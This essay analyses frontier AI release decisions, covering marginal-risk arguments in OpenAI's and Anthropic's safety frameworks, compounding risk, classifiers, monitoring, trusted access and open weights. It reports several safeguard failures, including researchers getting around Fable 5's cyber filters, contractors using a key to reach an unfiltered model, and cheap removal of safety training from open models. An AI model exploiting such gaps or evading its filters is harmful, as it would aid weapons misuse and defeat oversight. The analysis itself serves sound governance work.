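- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's wording is narrower, allowing a change in required safeguards. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But the provision on changing safeguards covers Critical capability, so OpenAI could in principle relax those requirements too. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

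The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since they can't both be more protective than the other. But it also sets the minimum by the least careful developer's safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 30%, filters that stop 31% would meet the condition. If the rival has published its weights, almost any filter would. The main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards is therefore the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI does not quantify.

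To apply that condition properly, OpenAI would need to compare the models' abilities within each level. Two models could both be rated High in biology while one gives attackers a 0.08% chance of success and the other 0.11%. If OpenAI had the more capable model and removed its safeguards because the weaker one had none, the expected number of catastrophes could rise by more than a third.

### Anthropic's rules for marginal-risk arguments

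Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had a provision about competitors since the first version in 2023, but it was very narrow at first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how it widened. The first version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

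The third version, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic couldn't keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on 2 December.

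Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, the report covers the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and it includes a risk-benefit determination. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it thinks its marginal contribution is small.

Extra rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. It must then explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

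The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the Board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

This makes it harder for executives to use the argument on their own, but Anthropic itself judges whether the rules apply. If it concludes that absolute risk is low, it doesn't have to analyze competitors or get special approval. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem with the old escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to call a marginal increase small even when it wasn't. The trust's independence is also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026)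 reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks it poses are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from open weights that are already public fit that description well, but risks from a competitor's planned launch fit it poorly if the competitor would agree to wait or a government could require it to.

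### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic also makes commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

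| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
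| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay if a close competitor has weak protections. Marginal-risk arguments are usually about this case, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, without committing to it.

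The first two commitments became more relevant in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

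Whether Anthropic must now delay anything depends on what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. Anthropic told the regulator it was still evaluating the implications.

### Does one company's restraint lower total risk?

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach argue that a developer should care about what its decision changes. In the last row of the first table, withholding the new version prevents no attacks, because attackers use the rival's model. The developer loses money, and its users lose some convenience or have to switch.

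Withholding the model could even make things worse, because the rival with weaker safeguards would gain revenue and influence over industry practice, and the careful developer would have less to spend on safety research. Attackers' behavior would probably not change much, since they already had reason to choose the model with the weakest filters.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares the present with a world in which Anthropic, the company he heads, doesn't exist. He argues that Anthropic can lower total risk because other companies copy its methods. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that this works better for a leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

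Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience. The argument also supports the company's existence much better than it supports any single launch, since Anthropic could probably keep most of its influence while delaying one model by three months.

The companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after the Hugging Face break-in. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called for coordination to slow down. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company can calculate its marginal risk correctly and still end up in more danger than any of them wanted.

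But competition doesn't always stop a company from pausing alone. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that it would not pace the frontier on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that a month later the company paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company might still give up a long pause if its rivals kept releasing.

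### Risks that belong to nobody

If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing. Withdrawing both would force attackers back to the open-weight model and prevent 0.003 catastrophes a year. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, but the two people killed him together. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

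Developers' marginal risks can add up to less than the total risk, and the gap grows as the risks do. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5%, and it would be 75% with only two of them, so each developer's marginal risk is 12.5 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of the total that aren't attributed to any developer. If each developer's chance were 1%, the total would be 2.97% and the marginal risks would add up to 2.94%. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide when the danger is greatest, though it is reasonable when each developer's risk is small and separate.

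A defender can reply that shared responsibility doesn't tell a company what to do when it can't control the others. If the second gunman will certainly fire, the first saves nobody by lowering his gun, though many people would still think he should. In practice, a company is also rarely certain what its rivals will do, and it can offer to stop if they stop. Anthropic's second commitment, to match competitors that contain the risk, comes close to such an offer.

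Regulation would solve the problem more directly. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be doing more to get stronger rules. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development.

The example of the three developers assumed independent risks, but developers use similar methods and may fail for the same reason. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%, of which the fifth developer adds 6.6 percentage points. If all five depend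 on one method that has a 10% chance of failing, the chance is 10% and the fifth developer adds nothing.

A shared weakness can thus make every company's marginal risk close to zero while the total risk stays at 10%. A defender could answer that one company's restraint then achieves little, and that the company should concentrate on fixing the method and publishing the fix. But someone has to find the fix before the models become dangerous, and a general slowdown would leave more time for that.

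### How a release changes its own baseline

A release can change rivals' plans, which marginal-risk estimates usually treat as fixed. Competitors may launch sooner to keep their customers, or learn from the new model how to improve their own. Suppose releasing the new version leads a rival to launch a model with weaker filters three months early, and that model adds 0.004 catastrophes a year. Those three months add 0.001, which doubles the effect of the original release. The developer then can't defend its launch by saying the rival would have launched anyway.

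Even information about safety can speed up competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may slow the race, but it also makes the company's account of its risks harder for outsiders to check.

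Rivals may also copy good practices. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. They hope others will also adopt Anthropic's Risk Reports, but worry that some will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The spread of frameworks shows that companies imitate one another's policies, but it is much weaker evidence that the frameworks made models safer, or that a company must release a more capable model to get a good practice copied.

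Moving baselines also reverse the usual order of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risks. A developer that relaxes its requirements after a rival's launch changes those criteria late, when it already has a model ready and a commercial reason to release it. OpenAI partly avoids this by stating in advance its conditions for adjusting its requirements.

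### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer may release any model that raises risk by no more than 10% over the last one. Each release multiplies the previous risk by 1.1, so after n releases the risk is 1.1ⁿ times what it was at the start. With a starting risk of 0.01 catastrophes a year, the totals are:

| Releases | Multiple of starting risk | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
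| 1 | 1.10 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.0146 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.0195 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 0.0214 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.0259 |

Each of the ten releases follows the rule, but together they multiply the risk by 2.59. An absolute limit of twice the starting risk would stop the eighth release. Anthropic made five such steps in one line of models in the year or so from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, and at that pace an eighth would come within about two years. If several companies take turns releasing models and each compares its model with the best one available, they reach the limit sooner.

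Lowering the allowance only slows the process. At 5% per release, the fifteenth release passes the same limit.

The calculation assumes that nothing else reduces the risk. If better vaccines and DNA screening cut the risk by 5% between releases, ten releases would multiply it by about 1.55 instead of 2.59. A developer may therefore be able to justify a series of small increases, but it has to show that defences are improving fast enough, which it can't do by comparing a new model with its last one.

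Anthropic's regular Risk Reports offer some protection because they must cover absolute risk across all its public models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small capability increases might never trigger that requirement. The regular reports could still show the accumulated risk, but Anthropic sets no numerical limit at which it must stop.

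A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to measure. No uplift trial so far could reliably detect a 10% difference between one model and the next, so a developer that compared only successive models could find "no significant difference" ten times in a row. After ten such increases, the tenth model would differ from the starting point by a factor of 2.59, which a reasonably large trial could detect.

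## How safeguards and restricted access change the balance

Every release combines a model, a set of safeguards and a group of users, and the developer chooses among these packages, not just between models. In the invented example, the break-even uplift of 1.3 assumed no safeguards. Suppose the developer adds biology filters that stop 90% of the added harm. The release then breaks even at an uplift of

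1 + $3 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 billion) = 4.0.

The filters will also block some harmless requests. If this reduces the benefit by 5%, to $2.85 billion a year, the break-even uplift falls to 3.85. At an uplift of 2, the release had a net cost of $7 billion a year without filters, but has a net benefit of $1.85 billion a year with them.

The result depends much more on how well the filters work than on what they cost users:

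| Share of added harm stopped | Break-even uplift if users lose nothing | Break-even uplift if users lose 5% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 3.85 |
| 99% | 31 | 29.5 |

A developer that believes its filters stop 99% of the harm, when they stop 90%, will set its break-even uplift nearly eight times too high. This calculation assumes that a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm. At $10 trillion, filters that stop 90% of the harm raise the break-even uplift only from 1.03 to 1.3.

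A safeguard that stops 90% of dangerous requests may prevent more or less than 90% of the harm. If each request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer may be useless to someone who needs twenty. Developers therefore have to test their safeguards against people who persist through a whole task.

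Replacing a model with a more capable one can even reduce risk if the new model has better safeguards. In the earlier comparison of baselines, the expected number of catastrophes a year was 0.008 if attackers had only the best open-weight model, and 0.010 if they had the developer's last model. Suppose the last model had no filters, and the developer replaces it with the new one, whose filters stop 90% of the harm it would otherwise add to the open-weight baseline. The expected number then falls from 0.010 to 0.0083. This reduction requires the developer to withdraw the old model, because attackers could otherwise keep using it.

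### Filters, monitoring and identity checks

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers to block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A wide "safety margin" like this lets fewer dangerous requests through but also blocks more harmless requests from students, doctors and programmers.

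Even an accurate filter flags far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose ten of the 50 million users in the example are attackers, and a filter catches all ten but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 500,000 innocent people, or 50,000 for every attacker.

How much a false alarm affects those people depends on what happens to the flagged request. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests for its Fable 5 model to an older model. In the interface that other companies build on, Anthropic blocks flagged requests unless the company has set up a fallback, so one false alarm could interrupt an automated job. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that they now depend on a control they don't operate.

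Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests, including attacks that a filter judging each request alone would miss. It requires keeping records, which reduces users' privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it.

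Some customers objected. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, where, by default, the customer does any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. This restores their privacy but presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to spot slow or complicated attacks from those accounts.

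Identity checks establish who a user is and why they need a restricted ability. They let a developer relax its filters for people with a good reason, but applicants must do paperwork and wait, and some won't qualify. An independent researcher may have the same need as a university laboratory but much less evidence to prove it.

Some safeguards also protect the developer's business. Fable 5's classifiers cover attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model and requests for help building the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic argues that copies could spread without safeguards and that faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. Both concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, so its judgment about how broad they should be is less reliable.

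### One model in two configurations

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then released its successor in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 has the new filters, and Mythos 5 has the cyber filters lifted for selected partners.

For cybersecurity, the filters appear to have removed most of the added danger. Anthropic found that with the filters running, Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and didn't find one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. As long as the filters hold, Fable 5 gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer. In sessions where the filters didn't trigger, users got essentially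 the full ability of Mythos 5.

Anthropic was less sure where to set limits in biology. It judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Six teams are too few to show that the model makes expertise unnecessary, but the result gave Anthropic reason to worry about groups with money and general training.

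Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In its August account of the decision, Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filters. For most users, such as programmers, this was better than waiting because they could use the model at once. Biologists were no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release.

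But the biologist still lost the improvement. Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, which could mean that every user is rerouted in one session in twenty, or that one user in twenty is rerouted in nearly all of them. Professional biologists were rerouted in nearly all of theirs. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reports that its protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, but it doesn't say how much faster they would have been with Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting.

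In the example, blocking 5% of sessions would lose 5% of the benefit only if those sessions were worth as much, on average, as the others. They could be worth far more if they include drug research.

#### Adjustments after launch

Anthropic first made the filters stricter. On 12 June it suspended both models after the US government imposed export controls in response to a report that researchers at Amazon had got around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the report, but it trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

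Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters on 7 August. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, mainly because the model could now answer ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. Three weeks later, *Expanding support for scientists* still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. The update therefore helped patients and students much more than the scientists who had lost the most.

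The next version, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than before because the model was more capable, and its filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

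These percentages measure how often safeguards intervene, or how much that has changed. They don't measure what share of blocked requests were harmless. Publishing that share for each profession would give a better idea of how much safeguards hinder legitimate users.

Comparing the two configurations' scores also shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a test of coding by AI agents, while the same model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap on a test of computing for scientific research, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Even when a general test score falls by only a few points, someone whose work consists of the blocked tasks can lose all of the model's benefit.

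### Trusted-access programmes

A developer can recover some of the lost benefit by giving vetted users access to the restricted abilities they need. Anthropic has separate programmes for security work and the life sciences, and each relaxes only the filters in its own field.

These programmes took time to open. In June Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join in the coming weeks. By 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, it had enrolled its first participants. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic at first offered it only to organisations in the United States. On its current page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply.

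Vetting doesn't remove the risk from the people it admits. A trained scientist with a well-equipped laboratory has the best case for getting an unfiltered model, but could also do the most harm with it if they wanted to. A restricted-access programme is safer than general release only if attackers are much rarer among its members, or if the developer can watch a small group more closely.

Restricted access also gives developers power that nobody assigned to them. OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme too, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may fall behind an equally skilled competitor that has it. Forrester adds that access to Mythos requires money as well as approval. If attackers target the organisations that were refused, a programme that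 protects its members well could leave everyone else no safer.

Developers can give people the results of a powerful model without giving them unrestricted use of it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to build Mythos into existing security tools. Anthropic's own Claude Security scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and suggests repairs for a person to review. That covers much of what an ordinary company needs, and it gives an attacker fewer options than an open-ended conversation with the model would.

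People excluded from a model also lose less when the next-best model is nearly as good. On a test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The gap was larger on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, where Mythos scored 89.6% and Opus 81.3%. A vetted scientist who can use only Opus may therefore lose little. But if Opus is that close to Mythos, its filters matter nearly as much as those on Mythos, and far more people can use Opus.

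### When the filters were not running

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the filters cover everyone with access to the model. But for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

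A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies had no screening that could stop even people seeking help with known weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

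Anthropic later had one of its models read every message people had sent to find out whether anyone had misused the access. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises where testers deliberately asked dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

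That is fairly good evidence that no contractor got extensive help with a weapon, although the search would have missed anything dangerous that the model failed to detect. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the safeguards are. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

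In a second failure involving the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It found that no one had taken model weights or customer data.

Such gaps can matter even if few people can use them, because attackers look for the weakest point. Suppose the filters in the example stop 90% of the added harm from users they cover, but one attacker in ten can find a route without filters. The filters then stop only 81% of the added harm overall, and the break-even uplift falls from 4.0 to about 2.6, before counting any loss to users. If half the attackers could find the route, it would fall to about 1.5. Testing only the filters would not reveal this drop, because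 they would still work as well as before on the users they cover.

Stolen weights would be worse, since a thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Anthropic wrote in June that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, but it didn't believe states were prioritizing this. It judged the catastrophic risk from new biological or chemical weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

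### Correcting a mistake after release

A developer that hosts its model can change the safeguards and who has access when it learns something new. Anthropic widened and then narrowed Fable 5's filters without releasing a new model, and it cut off access to both models on the day the government's order arrived. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so all users lost access. Withdrawing a model also can't retract answers it has already given.

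Publishing the weights removes most of these options. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) add that safety tests of the original model reveal little about modified copies. They cite research in which people removed the safety training from published models for a few hundred dollars or less. For an open release of the version in the example, the relevant break-even uplift is therefore close to 1.3, however good the filters are on the developer's own service.

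The difference grows if the developer underestimates the uplift. Suppose it releases the new version believing the uplift is 1.1, and learns three months later that it is 2. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it immediately, the release has added 0.0025 expected catastrophes without filters, or 0.00025 with filters that stop 90% of the harm. If it has published the weights, the release keeps adding 0.01 a year until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. Over three years, that adds up to 0.03, which is 12 times the total for the hosted model without filters and 120 times the total with them.

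Toh and Jain list several advantages of open weights: private use on one's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. Open weights also avoid several drawbacks of safeguards on hosted models, because someone who runs an open model doesn't have to hand over records, apply for access or accept a filter that misjudges their work.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Models for teaching would be open to anyone, and models for research would require more checks as they became more capable. Vetted organisations could use the most capable models under close supervision but couldn't download the weights. Toh and Jain want independent public bodies, not developers, to define the tiers. Tiered access would preserve the benefits of openness where the potential harm is small. But someone would still have to assign each model to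 a tier, using the same dangerous-capability tests that can't distinguish an uplift of 1.03 from one of 2.

Because a developer can't take back published weights, it makes sense to require stronger evidence for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it. A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. People who need their own copy would have to wait, but the developer would learn how people use the model, and defences would have time to improve. In the example, a developer that planned to wait a year and discovered the higher uplift after three months would never publish the weights.

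## What developers' policies and the law say about benefits

Filters, monitoring and restricted access reduce the risk of a release but rarely remove it, so a developer needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Company policies and laws contain two kinds of rule. Under a threshold rule, if the model exceeds a limit set in advance, the developer must add safeguards or hold it back, however useful it is. Under a balancing rule, a release is allowed only if its benefits justify the remaining risk. Medicines regulators apply this kind of rule when they approve a drug with severe side effects because it treats a fatal disease.

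Suppose the developer in the invented example has set its threshold at 60% on the biology test. The new version scores 46%, so a threshold rule would let the developer release it even if users gained nothing. A later version that scored 61% would need stronger safeguards before release, even if it could save thousands of lives. Under a balancing rule, the developer would have to justify even the 46% version by comparing the $3 billion a year users gain with the 0.001 catastrophes a year the release adds.

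Most policies and laws governing AI releases use thresholds. Anthropic's policy did too until February 2026, when the company replaced its fixed conditions with a promise to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

### Anthropic's change from fixed conditions to a balance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. Apart from the clause about competitors, the policy made no allowance for a model's usefulness. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to wait until they were.

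When Anthropic announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the old rule had partly worked. Having to comply had pushed the company to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and it had put the third safety level into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But the thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

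Another problem was that Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined. It now thought the safeguards they called for would be very hard for one company to achieve and might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called it "currently not possible" to meet a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic had also hoped governments would help by this stage, but they had moved slowly.

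Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. The change it made instead has one similar effect, because the company no longer has to stop when it can't meet the original standard. Unlike the rejected option, the change requires Anthropic to publish the gap between its safeguards and the standard it recommends.

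Anthropic gave up a fixed limit because it couldn't measure the danger well enough or control it alone. Neither reason concerns the size of the benefits. Poor measurement is just as much of a problem when weighing risks against benefits, since someone who can't tell whether a risk exceeds a limit will also struggle to tell whether it exceeds the benefits.

### What the risk-benefit determination requires

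Anthropic introduced the new approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and kept it in four updates by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to explain whether, and if so why, the company believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". The requirement for this risk-benefit determination is one sentence long.

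Anthropic may assess benefits by any method and express them in dollars, lives or words. The sentence doesn't specify a baseline, so Anthropic may compare a model with its predecessor, with competitors' models or with no AI at all. It doesn't have to consider whether a delay or a restricted release would keep most of the benefits at less risk. The word "whether" allows for a negative answer, but the clause doesn't specify what Anthropic would then have to do.

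It is also unclear whose benefits count. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". That would include a model's value to its users and to patients or bank customers who never use it. But when Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must add an analysis of benefits that includes its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A company could gain a lot in those respects from a model that is of little use to anyone else.

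The determination doesn't have to come before a launch, either. Risk Reports come out on their own schedule, and each covers all the models that were publicly available on a date up to 30 days before the report. Fable 5, for example, came out about two months before the next Risk Report. Executives still have to approve deployment plans, but they can release a model first and publish the case for its benefits later.

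Version 3.4 still contains thresholds, but for each one Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is strict and makes no exception for benefits. For instance, once a model can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to such a weapon and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It says it can't commit to the industry standard unilaterally.

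Zinner reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. It must also publish Risk Reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. These duties are substantial, but none of them requires Anthropic to delay a release until the risk is below a fixed level, which was the purpose of a threshold under the old policy.

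### The benefits that Anthropic named in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, concludes that the company's continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep Anthropic in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities". The benefits therefore come from Anthropic being a leading AI company rather than from Claude Opus 4.6 or any other model.

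Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit. It can put extra effort into especially valuable uses, such as life sciences and education. It can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also inform the public and governments about what AI can do, more credibly than an outsider could. It counts only its "differential impacts", meaning those beyond what the AI industry as a whole provides. By that standard, if people could get similar help from ChatGPT, most of the everyday value they get from Claude wouldn't count.

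Anthropic's examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits on some plans, and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures describe prices and activity, but they don't show how many discoveries the scientists made sooner or what they would have used instead. Most of the other examples are research methods, publications and advice to policymakers, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the total benefit.

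Anthropic also described the risks in words. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage by AI and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. Its determination therefore compared verbal ratings with a list of activities. That may be enough when the risks are tiny, as Anthropic believed they were. It noted that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

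Anthropic also said that being a leading company can speed up AI development across the field, because competitors can copy its models' abilities or learn from its research, and its commercial success attracts investment. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic suggested that it could also help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states. Anthropic couldn't say whether acceleration is good or bad overall, and treated it as a caveat to its finding of low risk. But acceleration could easily be the largest single harm or benefit, and without knowing which it is, Anthropic has little basis for saying that the benefits outweigh the harms.

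There is a reasonable argument for judging the company as a whole. The February report covers the risks of all of Anthropic's activities, so comparing those risks with the benefits of one model would be inconsistent. Some benefits also depend on a series of releases. A company that never sold a competitive model could not pay for much safety research, and competitors would have less reason to copy its methods.

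A problem arises when someone uses the result to defend a particular release. Suppose Anthropic's position at the frontier is worth $10 billion a year to the world, and the company releases four models a year. If it justifies each release by the whole value of its position, it counts $40 billion of benefits when there are only $10 billion. For each release, it should count only the value its position would lose without that release. If withholding one model for three months would reduce that value by 2%, the benefit of releasing it now is $200 million, plus whatever its users gain in those three months.

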